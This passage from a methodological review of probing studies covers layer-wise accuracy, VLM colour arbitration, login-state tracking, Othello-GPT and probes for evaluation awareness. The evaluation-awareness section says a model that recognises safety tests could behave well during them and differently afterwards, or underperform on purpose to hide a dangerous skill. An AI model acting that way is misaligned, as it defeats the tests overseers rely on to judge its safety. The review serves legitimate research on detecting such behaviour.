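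A large enough $\alpha$ will therefore push every clip to "impossible", and would do the same with a probe trained on random labels. Alam also found that steering at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and took this as evidence that the physics representation is localised. But the effect was measured at layer 5, whose output later layers can't change. Measuring an output at the end of the network would make this experiment informative.

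*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) independently supports a rise in probe accuracy across V-JEPA 2's layers. The study used IntPhys2, a newer benchmark with two possible and two impossible clips per scene, and kept all clips from a scene in the same data split. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this standard one time in six, since 4 of the 24 orderings qualify. A small nonlinear probe scored 16%, about chance, a quarter of the way up the model and about 54% three quarters of the way up. The VideoMAE models also did better at middle to late depth, but with smaller gains and earlier peaks. Punzo and colleagues probed only four depths, none earlier than a quarter of the way up, so their results are weak evidence about the first blocks.

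Taken together, the evidence for emergence is good in V-JEPA 2 and poor in VideoMAE-base.

### How to test whether a curve is flat

Similar scores, such as 201 and 202 out of 288, are not enough to show that accuracy is the same across layers. In an invented test with 20 clips, a probe gets 12 right at an early layer and 16 at a later one, with six clips changing from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but the difference is not significant under an exact McNemar test, which compares two classifiers on the same items ($p = 0.29$). If a curve counts as flat whenever the difference is not significant, almost any curve will look flat in a small enough study.

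Saying that accuracy is flat across layers is a claim of equivalence, so it requires a margin $\delta$, the largest difference too small to matter, chosen before looking at the scores. The usual procedure tests whether the true difference is greater than $-\delta$ and whether it is less than $\delta$. Both tests pass at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

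The interval should be paired, because both probes classify the same clips. Let $b$ be the number of clips that only the later layer's probe gets right and $c$ the number that only the earlier one gets right. With $n$ clips in total, the difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat d) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

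Clips that both probes get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the numerator of either formula. For Alam's layers 0 and 5, $b - c = 1$ and $n = 288$, but $b + c$ isn't reported. If exactly one probe is right on 41 clips, the 90% interval runs from $-3.3$ to $4.0$ points. If the probes' errors are unrelated, that number would be about 121, and the interval would run from $-5.9$ to $6.6$ points. The interval fits within a five-point margin only if $b + c$ is at most 65, and within a two-point margin only if it is at most 7. Whether these two accuracies support a claim of flatness therefore depends on how many clips only one probe gets right.

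The ± figures in Alam's table can't replace this calculation. They appear to measure how much each layer's score varies across folds, and some of that variation may come from hard folds that lower both scores together. Even the paired intervals are probably too narrow, since matched clips aren't independent. Resampling whole scenes and recomputing the difference between layers each time would solve both problems.

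Five points is also a generous margin, because with accuracy at 70% and chance at 50%, it is a quarter of the above-chance accuracy. A whole profile can be called flat only if every layer stays within the margin. In Alam's results, the probe classifies 23 fewer clips correctly at layer 7 than at layer 5, so at most the first half of this curve could count as flat.

It is easy to make the same mistake when comparing models. On a second benchmark, Punzo and colleagues found that most differences between model sizes weren't significant, and concluded that size is generally not decisive there. They trained each probe with three random seeds. Three runs can easily miss a real difference, and varying the seed captures variation in how the probe trains, not the uncertainty from using a limited set of test videos.

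### Colours that a model encodes but doesn't report

As with negation, a probe may easily read a signal that the model's answer does not reflect. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, studied this in ten vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and feed them to a language model along with a question. They used 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours. A model asked the colour of a blue banana, for example, may answer "yellow". They call an answer "grounded" if it follows the picture rather than prior knowledge, which differs from the symbol grounding in Wu and colleagues' text experiments.

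Linear probes could read the visual attribute from early layers. In the seven smaller models, AUC was between 0.865 and 1.000 at 10% depth and at least 0.987 at 50% depth. The probe's average confidence at 10% depth differed by no more than 0.022 between pictures where the visual answer won and pictures where the prior won. In InternVL2, AUC rounded to 1.000, although the prior won on 212 of the 493 pictures. An AUC that high leaves almost no room for the attribute to be badly encoded in those 212 pictures, which is better evidence than a non-significant difference between the groups would be.

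The early signal isn't surprising, because colour is in the pixels and the image has already gone through a vision encoder before it reaches the language model's first layer. The average pixel colour of each picture would be a natural static baseline. The probes may also be detecting something other than "blue". Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would better distinguish the attribute from features that correlate with it. In an altered picture, one such feature might be a trace of the editing.

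To follow the competition between "blue" and "yellow", they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation. For a set of spellings $\mathcal{T}$ of one answer, the score at layer $\ell$ is

$$\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \mathrm{LN}\!\left(h^{(\ell)}\right) \cdot W[t],$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the last token's activation, $\mathrm{LN}$ is the final normalisation and $W[t]$ is the output vector for token $t$. They looked for the first layer where the visual answer moves ahead of the prior one and stays ahead at the next layer. Its average depth ranged from 36% of the network in DeepSeek-Janus to 71% in Qwen2-VL. So a probe could read the visual signal well before the model's own output layer would favour it.

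An early crossover didn't guarantee a good result. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60% depth and InternVL2 at 66%, but the visual answer was ahead at the final layer on 96% of pictures in the first model and 58% in the second. Across the seven smaller models, this success rate correlated at 0.847 with the final gap between the two scores, but at only 0.198 with encoding strength, measured as the distance between activations for the altered and normal picture. The first correlation is close to circular, because success is defined as a positive final gap, and the second is based on only seven models. Encoding strength also barely predicted the outcome for individual pictures, with an AUC of 0.528, which is a more useful result than either correlation.

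The comparison between right and wrong answers also depends on how success is defined. By the logit measure, InternVL2 favoured the visual word on 58% of pictures, but its accuracy before any intervention was 83.6% in the steering experiments, which used 293 of the same pictures. The model may therefore answer correctly on some pictures that the logit measure counts as failures, for instance if its answer doesn't begin with the colour. Repeating the probe comparison with success judged by the written answers would show whether the result holds up.

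To test whether the models use the colour, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took each altered picture and replaced the activations at one layer with those from the normal picture. When they did this at every token position, 60% to 84% of answers switched from the colour shown in the altered picture to the object's usual colour. Replacing activations only at the last token switched at most 1% of answers, and replacing them only at text tokens switched at most 2%. Replacing them only at image tokens produced nearly the whole effect in most models, but in Qwen2-VL it switched only 57% of answers, compared with 82% for all tokens.

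At the depth tested, the colour that determines the answer is therefore still mostly in the image tokens. Unlike a probe, the swap gives evidence that the model uses this information. It is weaker evidence about how the model resolves the conflict, because swapping all the image tokens replaces nearly everything the later layers receive about the picture. We would then expect a model that works properly to answer "yellow".

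They also tried to correct the wrong answers. They averaged the activations separately for altered and normal pictures, then added a multiple of the difference at every token position. A second version adjusted selected features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many rarely active features. The best settings improved accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points in three models. For InternVL2, the autoencoder version corrected 14 answers but made 3 correct ones wrong. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because they are for the best of five layers.

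In InternVL2, steering gained up to 3.8 points at layer 3 but at most 0.3 at the layer where the visual answer overtakes the prior, which is where one might expect it to work best if the models encode the colour well but underuse it. The colour was already perfectly readable at layer 3, yet strengthening the signal there still changed some answers, so high probe accuracy doesn't mean that a signal is strong enough for the rest of the network.

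## Tracking an unstated state: a login session and a board game

Some properties, unlike the colour of a banana in a picture, appear nowhere in the input and can only be inferred from the order of events. In August 2026 a forum user published an experiment on one such property, using a simulated login system and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model.

Each session is a transcript of an AI agent's tool calls and their results, with some irrelevant turns mixed in. The agent may always read, but may write only when logged in. Three failed login attempts lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count of failures to zero. A session is in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or "rule broken", which is permanent. The transcript never names the state. The third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two, so the only way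 to know that the account is locked is to count the failed attempts.

Logistic regression probes were trained to predict the state from the model's activations at every new event in about 4,000 sessions, with no session in both the training and test sets. They were right 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common state would score 20%, and a classifier that used only the words of the transcript scored 76.9%. Most of the accuracy is therefore available without the model, so the average is weak evidence that the model follows the events.

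### The same events in a different order

Here are two short invented sessions.

| Session | Events | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A | Failed login, successful login, logout | Zero failures |
| B | Successful login, logout, failed login | One failure |

Both contain the same three events, so a method that ignores order must give the same answer for both and get one wrong. If 60 of every 100 sessions with these events end like A, its best strategy is to answer "zero failures" every time, which scores 60%. In general, with $b$ for the collection of events and $s$ for the state, no order-blind method can beat

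$$\sum_b P(b)\,\max_s P(s \mid b).$$

In cases where the events alone don't determine the state, the author put this ceiling at 60.4%. The word-count classifier scored 53% on these cases and the probe scored 80.8%, so the probe must be getting some information about order from the model.

The probe may not need a model that follows the session. Session A ends with a logout and session B with a failed login, so the last event is enough to tell them apart. The probe reads the model at the newest event, where the last event should be easy to detect. Unless a rule has been broken, a successful login always leads to "logged in" and a logout to "zero failures", two of the states the probe identified best, at 96%. A fairer baseline would give a classifier the event counts and the most recent login, logout or failed attempt.

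Two longer sessions are harder to tell apart.

| Session | Events | State at the end |
|---|---|---|
| C | Failed login, successful login, logout, failed login, failed login | Two failures |
| D | Successful login, logout, failed login, failed login, failed login | Locked |

Now the last two events are the same as well, and the answer depends on how many failures came after the logout. On positions where the events alone don't determine the answer, the probe scored at chance (50.8%) when the choice was limited to "two failures" and "locked". No layer did meaningfully better, and stating the rules at the start of the transcript raised the score only to 56%. The probe's success is therefore at least compatible with a model that tracks the latest login or logout and doesn't count failures.

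The model may still be able to count. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that language models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than building up a state step by step across tokens or layers. The login transcripts contain no question about the state, so the model may not need to count at the positions the author probed. One could test this by adding the question "Is the account locked?" and probing its last token. Training also matters. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) found that models trained or fine-tuned to work out the order of objects after a series of swaps consistently learn one of two tracking mechanisms.

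### When the probe is guessing

The probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time immediately after a second failed login. This fell to 34% after two to four irrelevant turns and 10% after five to eight, mostly because the probe predicted "locked" instead. For sessions that were actually locked, accuracy rose from 59% just after the last failure to as much as 96%. The paper describes this as the model becoming more certain that the account is locked.

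A simpler explanation is that the probe has learned from the training data to answer "locked" when the last failure was long ago. A locked session can leave that state only by breaking a rule, while a session with two failures changes state at the next login attempt, so long quiet stretches are probably more common in locked sessions. Giving both states the same number of irrelevant turns would test this.

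To find out whether the model encoded a wrong count or no count, the author trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their answers wherever the original probe had been wrong. If the activations encoded a wrong state, both probes should find it. They agreed in only 34% of these cases, and in at most 62% for any pair of confused states, even though the original probe had been 79% to 93% confident. The author concludes that the original probe was guessing.

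This check takes minutes, and it helps with a problem in Choo and colleagues' deceptive requests, where a mistake could come from either the probe or the model. Low agreement is good evidence against a stable wrong belief, but high agreement is harder to interpret because two probes can learn the same shortcut.

### Why the author reports layer 18

Probe accuracy was highest at layer 4, but the main results come from layer 18. As a control for memorised templates, the author also trained probes on arbitrary labels that depended only on a transcript's phrasing. The author concluded from the early layers' results on this control that their high scores on the real task came partly from memorised templates. Probes on an untrained copy of the model scored much lower, and their accuracy fell with depth.

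Reporting the lower score was the cautious choice. Still, the control shows that an early probe can recognise templates, which would help it predict the state only if some phrasings occur more often with some states than with others. Training probes on one set of phrasings and testing them on another, at both layers, would measure how much of the layer-4 score depends on recognising templates. The author repeated the experiments with different wording, but also stated the rules at the start of those transcripts.

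All of this comes from one forum post about one model and one login protocol. The author planned to test whether the probe could predict when the model would break a rule but didn't run the test, so it is unknown whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

### The board in Othello-GPT

An older experiment with the same structure did include such a test. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a straight line. The model, called Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "C5, D6" and learned to predict legal ones. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the rate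 was still only 0.02% when they retrained the model on data that left out one of the four possible openings.

The board is never in the input. Li and colleagues probed for it by classifying each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, and linear probes worked too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) compared the two labellings on its own eight-layer model. The table combines its results with Li and colleagues' error rates, converted to accuracy. Layer 1 is the output of the first block.

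| Layer | Untrained network, nonlinear probe, black/white | Trained network, nonlinear probe, black/white | Trained network, linear probe, black/white | Trained network, linear probe, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 88.7% | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 92.5% | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 74.5% | 95.2% | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 96.6% | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 74.0% | 97.6% | 75.6% | 99.1% |
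| 6 | 73.8% | 98.2% | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 73.8% | 98.3% | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 73.6% | 95.4% | 74.9% | 99.5% |

The linear black/white curve is almost perfectly flat at about 75%, and simple arithmetic explains the level. About 53% of squares are empty. A probe that knows which squares are occupied, but guesses the colour of each disc, scores

$$0.53 + 0.47 \times 0.5 \approx 0.765.$$

Discs never leave the board in Othello, so a square is occupied if it is one of the four starting squares or appears in the list of moves. A probe given only the moves, without their order, would therefore produce roughly the same flat curve, and the untrained network reaches nearly the same accuracy.

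Colour is missing from that curve because it is an XOR, like Leung's net sentiment. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. The model represents "mine" and "yours" along directions that a linear probe can use, but identifying black and white requires combining these with whose turn it is. The same network therefore gives a flat or a rising curve depending on which of two equivalent descriptions of the board the researcher chooses. A flat curve near a word-count baseline can mean that the network adds nothing, or that the label doesn't match how the network encodes the property.

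### Checking the first layer of the board curve

Nanda and colleagues' table gives 90.9% for mine/yours at $x^0$, which they define as the token embeddings, but the row almost certainly begins after the first block. The embedding vector depends only on the latest move and its position in the game, so it can't encode most of the board. A nonlinear probe scored 63.4% at $x^0$ on black, white and empty, and mine/yours can't be much easier than that, since the move's position in the game nearly always reveals whose turn it is. Their figures also match Hazineh and colleagues' to within 0.1 points at every layer if the row begins after the first block.

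The first block still accounts for much of the accuracy. Some attention heads there attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. Together they can give later layers a record of who placed each disc, which is a good first guess at who owns it now but is wrong where a later move flipped the disc. The rise from 91% to 99.5% may largely reflect these flips, which become easier to decode over the same layers. When Nanda and colleagues probed for the discs flipped by the latest move, the F1 score (an accuracy measure suited to rare events) rose from 75 to 97. A baseline given who placed each disc, but not which discs flipped, would show how much of the 91% reflects real tracking.

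A first block can recover less of the board state in chess, because pieces leave their squares. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that a linear probe can read very little board state from the activations after a chess model's first layer. It also reports that in chess, too, linear probes work when pieces are labeled mine/yours and fail when they are labeled white/black.

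### Does Othello-GPT use the board?

Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted an error for each illegal move predicted and each legal move omitted. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the model can't have learned its answers for those boards from games it had seen.

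Nanda and colleagues got an equally large effect, reducing errors from 2.72 to 0.10, by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream. Their result is much better evidence than Alam's steering of a video model, because they measured the model's moves rather than the probe's output.

High probe accuracy again did not reliably show where the model uses the information. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, and edits worked best in the middle layers. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, presumably because the model had already used the board to choose its moves, even though probes there were 99.5% accurate. Probes could also read the board from a one-layer model that didn't use it, whereas a four-layer model with a single attention head per layer did use it.

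*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the work since 2022 as showing that the model first updates its board and then derives the legal moves from it. From about the midpoint of the game, however, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most remaining empty squares are legal and a simpler rule is enough. Editing the model's internal board still changed the predictions at that stage, so the model may use both methods. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learn the board layout and represent it in very similar ways. These models were also trained on Othello games, so we can't tell from the results how well a general-purpose model tracks a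 login session without having been trained on that task.

### Moving a probe between layers

Neither experiment shows whether early and late probes detect the same thing. The transfer test seems a natural way to find out. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* looked for two components of jealousy in eight models: how far another person outperforms the narrator, and how much the narrator cares about the field. The paper attributes its early peaks to surface cues such as sentence length, because probes trained on those early layers transferred poorly to later ones.

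The conclusion may be correct, but it doesn't follow from the failed transfer. Suppose an early probe with weights $w$ gives an activation $h$ the score $w^\top h$, and the later blocks together amount to a rotation $R$. A new probe with weights $Rw$ gives exactly the same scores as before:

$$(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top R^\top R\, h = w^\top h.$$

The layer profile is therefore flat, and no content is lost. The old probe, however, now computes $w^\top R h$. Suppose angry messages were at $(1, 0)$ and calm ones at $(-1, 0)$. A rotation by $\theta$ moves them to $\pm(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and the old probe, which uses only the first coordinate, scores them $\pm\cos\theta$. At 90 degrees both scores are zero, so the probe can't distinguish angry messages from calm ones. The calculation is the same whether the direction represents anger or sentence length.

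In a residual stream, a block can rotate a feature only by also cancelling the old copy. A probe's failure to transfer between layers is therefore some evidence that later layers overwrote the early signal or obscured it with other content, either of which can happen to a real representation.

The tabular models in *Is One Layer Enough?* show that a layer can fail this kind of test even when its content is decodable. Each model receives a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. When the researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer, predictions were already good in the early layers. The model's original decoder, which normally runs after the last layer, did much worse on the same activations, so the early layers held the information in a form it couldn't use. The emotion study tested transfer in the opposite direction, but here too, failed transfer doesn't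 imply missing content.

Probes on these models transferred better to later layers than to earlier ones, but a row's own columns often predict its label, so a probe could rely on the raw columns at every layer. Nanda and colleagues found that probes at different layers of Othello-GPT have similar directions, and the edits give independent evidence that the board representation is real. The emotion study has weaker intervention evidence for its view of the early layers, because steering there had erratic effects.

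A more direct test of the suspected sentence-length cue than transfer would be to trim both versions of each contrasting pair to the same length, retrain the early probes, and see whether the early peaks survive. In the study's example pair, a singer performs badly and is followed by someone who either amazes the audience or forgets the words. The second version is two words longer. If many pairs differ in the same direction, a probe could score well by detecting length.

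## Evaluation awareness: prompt format and model size

A language model has evaluation awareness if it internally distinguishes being tested from being used. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, or hide a dangerous skill by answering badly on purpose. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) points out that asking a model whether a prompt looks like a test itself suggests a test. The researchers instead probed the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

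### The 2025 probes

Nguyen and colleagues built their probes from pairs of prompts with the same multiple-choice question but different answers. In the set they relied on most, the question is whether the model knows it is being evaluated, and the answer is "Yes" in one prompt and "No" in the other. The probe at each layer is the difference between the average activations at the two answers, scaled to length one. Its score for a new prompt is the average projection of the prompt's token vectors onto that direction.

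Nguyen and colleagues trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers. For each training set, they kept the layer whose probe best separated test prompts from deployment prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). The best of these six probes had an AUROC of 0.829 at layer 24, and the worst had 0.642 at layer 71. They took this as support for the idea that earlier layers encode the distinction more clearly. But the two probes were trained on different sets, and layer 71 was the best layer for its set, so comparing their scores doesn't show how performance changes across layers for a single training set.

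The probe built from questions about being evaluated reached 0.816 at layer 23. On the same prompts, a classifier using only prompt length scored 0.584, one using the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the probe detects meaningful features rather than spurious correlations. These controls show that neither length nor special characters fully explains the probe's score, but vocabulary or layout still could.

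One reason for doubt is that Nguyen and colleagues also got a score of 0.795 from a probe trained on true-or-false questions about ordinary facts, with no mention of testing. A probe can therefore achieve most of the separation without training data about evaluation. They also noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that some misclassified user requests looked like benchmark maths questions.

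### User requests rewritten as benchmark questions

Devbunova (2026) objects in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that benchmark prompts differ from ordinary ones in format and genre as well as in context. Context is whether the prompt is meant to test the model or to get its help. Format is the layout, such as a question with four lettered options, and genre is the tone, such as formal or conversational.

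To separate them, Devbunova took first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them. One rewrite turned suitable requests into multiple-choice questions or school maths problems without mentioning a test. Another made the tone formal but kept the request free-form. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark that tests reasoning about conversations.

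The "standard" probe was trained to separate benchmark questions from ShareGPT requests of similar length. The "paired" probe was trained on all four combinations of format and context. Both are logistic regressions on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often each layer-24 probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompts | Intended context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
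|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Changing the format raised the standard probe's rate from 0% to 94.5%, while the formal rewrite left it at about 0%. Some early rewrites accidentally included answers. Removing these raised the rate from 55–70% to 94–95%, so leaked answers can't explain the effect.

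The standard probe's error rate on the reformatted requests is also nearly flat across depth. The probe wrongly flagged 94.3% of them at layer 8 and 94.6% at layer 31. Devbunova tested no layer before 8, so the experiment doesn't show whether the format cue was already readable at the input.

Devbunova concludes that standard probes don't reliably separate evaluation context from format, and explicitly doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness. Devbunova also claims that the paired probe learns the underlying context, but this is harder to accept because the probe's training and test prompts come from the same four sources. It could learn to recognise MuTual dialogue and DeepSeek's writing instead. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the ShareGPT requests. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment, which is unexpected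 if either had learned to recognise tests in general. Testing on a source held out of training would be a better check.

Whether the standard probe was wrong is also debatable. A person given a question with four lettered options would reasonably suspect a test, but could hardly recognise one from the first line of a casual dialogue. Devbunova's labels record where each prompt came from, which the model may have no way of knowing. Format is legitimate evidence about context, much as a neighbouring word is evidence about a word's part of speech. However, the experiment shows that the standard probe's accuracy cannot be treated as evidence that the model has inferred anything beyond format.

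Nguyen and colleagues' main training pairs have identical formats, so their probe couldn't learn a format cue from the contrast. The objection applies instead to the SAD prompts used to score it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that surface form largely predicts the labels used to score such probes, and that a direction built to carry no information about evaluation recovers much of each published score. Better training pairs don't fix this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) matches its 16 pairs in style, length and topic, but its evaluation data still include school maths problems and real user chats, which differ in format.

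### The best layer in eleven models

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied Nguyen and colleagues' method to 11 models and all 400 SAD prompts. The last column below shows Manek's relative depths converted to layers using each model's number of blocks.

| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of peak | Approximate layer |
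|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 8 of 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 27 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 35 of 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 16 of 28 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 1 of 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 2 of 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 23 of 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 14 of 46 |
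| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 6 of 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 12 of 28 |

In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best layer moves from late in the smaller models to early in the largest, except that the smallest Qwen peaks a third of the way through its layers. Both Llama models peak before the middle. AUROC doesn't rise steadily with size in any of the families, which is evidence against the power law proposed in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). That paper left Qwen out of its main analysis and treated Gemma 3 27B, whose best layer was layer 3, as an outlier.

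The two main explanations for the shift are that larger models work out the context sooner and that they make format cues linearly readable sooner. Manek cautiously favours a version of the first, in which small models rely on surface cues that become separable late and large models represent the context more abstractly from early on. It would be surprising for surface cues to become separable late, because they are usually the easiest thing to read in early layers. Manek tested whether the models had memorised the benchmark and found no sign of it, but didn't control for format.

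The very early peak in Qwen 14B is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. Manek reads the vectors that enter each block and numbers layers from one. If this description is literally accurate, layer 1 is the token embeddings, where a probe that averages over tokens is only a bag-of-words classifier.

At that layer the probe can't even contain information about evaluation. Suppose the "evaluation" answer is A in $n_A$ of the 203 training pairs and B in the other $n_B$. Qwen adds no position vector at the input, so the activation at the answer is simply the embedding $E_A$ or $E_B$, and the difference between the averages is

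$$\frac{n_A E_A + n_B E_B}{203} - \frac{n_B E_A + n_A E_B}{203} = \frac{n_A - n_B}{203}\,(E_A - E_B).$$

Since 203 is odd, this vector can't be exactly zero, and scaling it to length one gives the direction between the embeddings of two letters. An AUROC of 0.754 along that direction would have to come from differences in vocabulary between the two kinds of SAD prompts. If the published layer numbering is off by one, a single block has already run, and the answer token may contain information from the "Yes" or "No" beside it. Manek's code is public, so the numbering should be easy to check.

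### How stable the best layer is

The best layer may also vary too much to need either explanation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used the same kind of probe on a larger set of models. It found the peak for Gemma 2 9B at layer 4, whereas Manek found it at layer 41. Qwen3 14B peaked at layer 33 with thinking mode off and at layer 6 with it on, although the weights are the same and AUROC hardly changed (0.684 and 0.696). A setting in the prompt template therefore moved the peak nearly as far as model size did across Manek's whole range.

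*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) gives scores for every layer, which show how sharply accuracy can vary between adjacent layers. In Gemma 3 4B, AUROC is 0.44 at layer 12, 0.75 at layer 13, 0.44 at layer 14 and 0.72 at layer 15. A small change in the data could easily make a different layer the best one. Sampling error adds to this uncertainty, since with 200 prompts of each kind, a 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 extends about 0.05 in either direction.

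Singh and Chaudhary also argue that larger models rely less on format and more on context, but they use different evidence. They asked six models to explain whether a prompt came from a test, and had another model classify the explanations. Formatting and artificial-looking details accounted for 96% of Gemma 3 1B's explanations and 66% of Gemma 3 12B's. Between the same two models, reasoning about the prompt's purpose rose from 0.5% to 17.5%, and recognising a known benchmark rose from 1% to 15%. Larger models may simply write more sophisticated explanations, and Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the explanations needn't match the internal computation. They also found that the most influential 5% of tokens carried about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. A signal spread over more tokens could still be a format cue, since a layout involves many tokens.

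### A test that would separate the explanations

To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to pair each prompt format with each context, as Devbunova did, and train one probe for context and one for format at every layer of every model size in a family. They would test the probes on prompts from sources absent from training. If larger models infer the context at earlier layers, the context probe should succeed earlier as models grow, even though format no longer predicts the label. If larger models only expose format cues earlier, the format probe should be the one that succeeds earlier, and the context probe should be near chance in the early layers where Manek found the peaks.

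Nobody appears to have published this test. Nayan and colleagues came closest by scoring ten Gemma models on Devbunova's crossed prompts. They kept the probes built from questions about being evaluated and didn't train separate format probes. The table compares each model's best layer on SAD and on the crossed prompts, with AUROC in brackets.

| Model | Layers probed | Best layer on SAD | Best layer on crossed prompts |
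|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 25 | 16 (0.675) | 16 (0.680) |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 41 | 4 (0.755) | 4 (0.712) |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruct | 25 | 22 (0.687) | 13 (0.631) |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 41 | 4 (0.707) | 12 (0.718) |
| Gemma 3 1B, base | 25 | 16 (0.761) | 15 (0.697) |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 33 | 32 (0.772) | 2 (0.752) |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 47 | 46 (0.696) | 2 (0.665) |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruct | 25 | 11 (0.680) | 8 (0.745) |
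| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 33 | 13 (0.755) | 33 (0.673) |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruct | 47 | 16 (0.810) | 47 (0.728) |

On the crossed prompts, the best layer moves earlier with size in the base versions of Gemma 3 and later in the instruction-tuned versions. Neither explanation predicts this pattern. Average peak AUROC falls only from 0.73 to 0.70, which suggests that these probes don't depend on benchmark format alone, but they could still depend on other differences between the four sources. Each peak is also the best of 25 to 47 layers, chosen on the test data, while the average across layers is close to chance in most of the models.

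Nayan and colleagues make the stronger claim that the representation doesn't depend on format. In another experiment, they trained a logistic regression probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations for the original SAD prompts, and its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher when they rewrote the prompts. But these rewrites keep the original question and add the same instructions to every prompt, such as a request to answer in JSON. Any difference in wording or layout between the test questions and the user requests therefore remains, and a probe could use it before and after the rewrite.

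## Comparing models of different sizes

Most of the evidence on evaluation awareness across model sizes concerns which layer gives the best probe accuracy. Comparing how much accuracy improves from layer 0 to later layers is more informative. This gain will be small in models of any size if the probe relies on a cue in the input, but it should be larger in more capable models if the network has to compute the property.

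### The gain over layer 0

For each model $m$, one chooses a layer $\ell^*$ on held-out data, measures the probe's accuracy there and at layer 0 on separate test data, and subtracts:

$$G_m = \mathrm{Acc}_m(\ell^*) - \mathrm{Acc}_m(0)$$

The test is whether $G_m$ grows with model size. At layer 0, the probe should average over the tokens, because probing only the last token would give chance accuracy in every model if that token is the same in every input.

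| Explanation | Layer 0 in larger models | Gain in larger models | Gain when the test set breaks the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early shortcut | Similar or higher | Small at every size | None |
| Emergence with depth, which small models manage badly | Similar | Appears or grows | Remains |
| Emergence with depth at every size tested | Similar | Large, but about the same | Remains |
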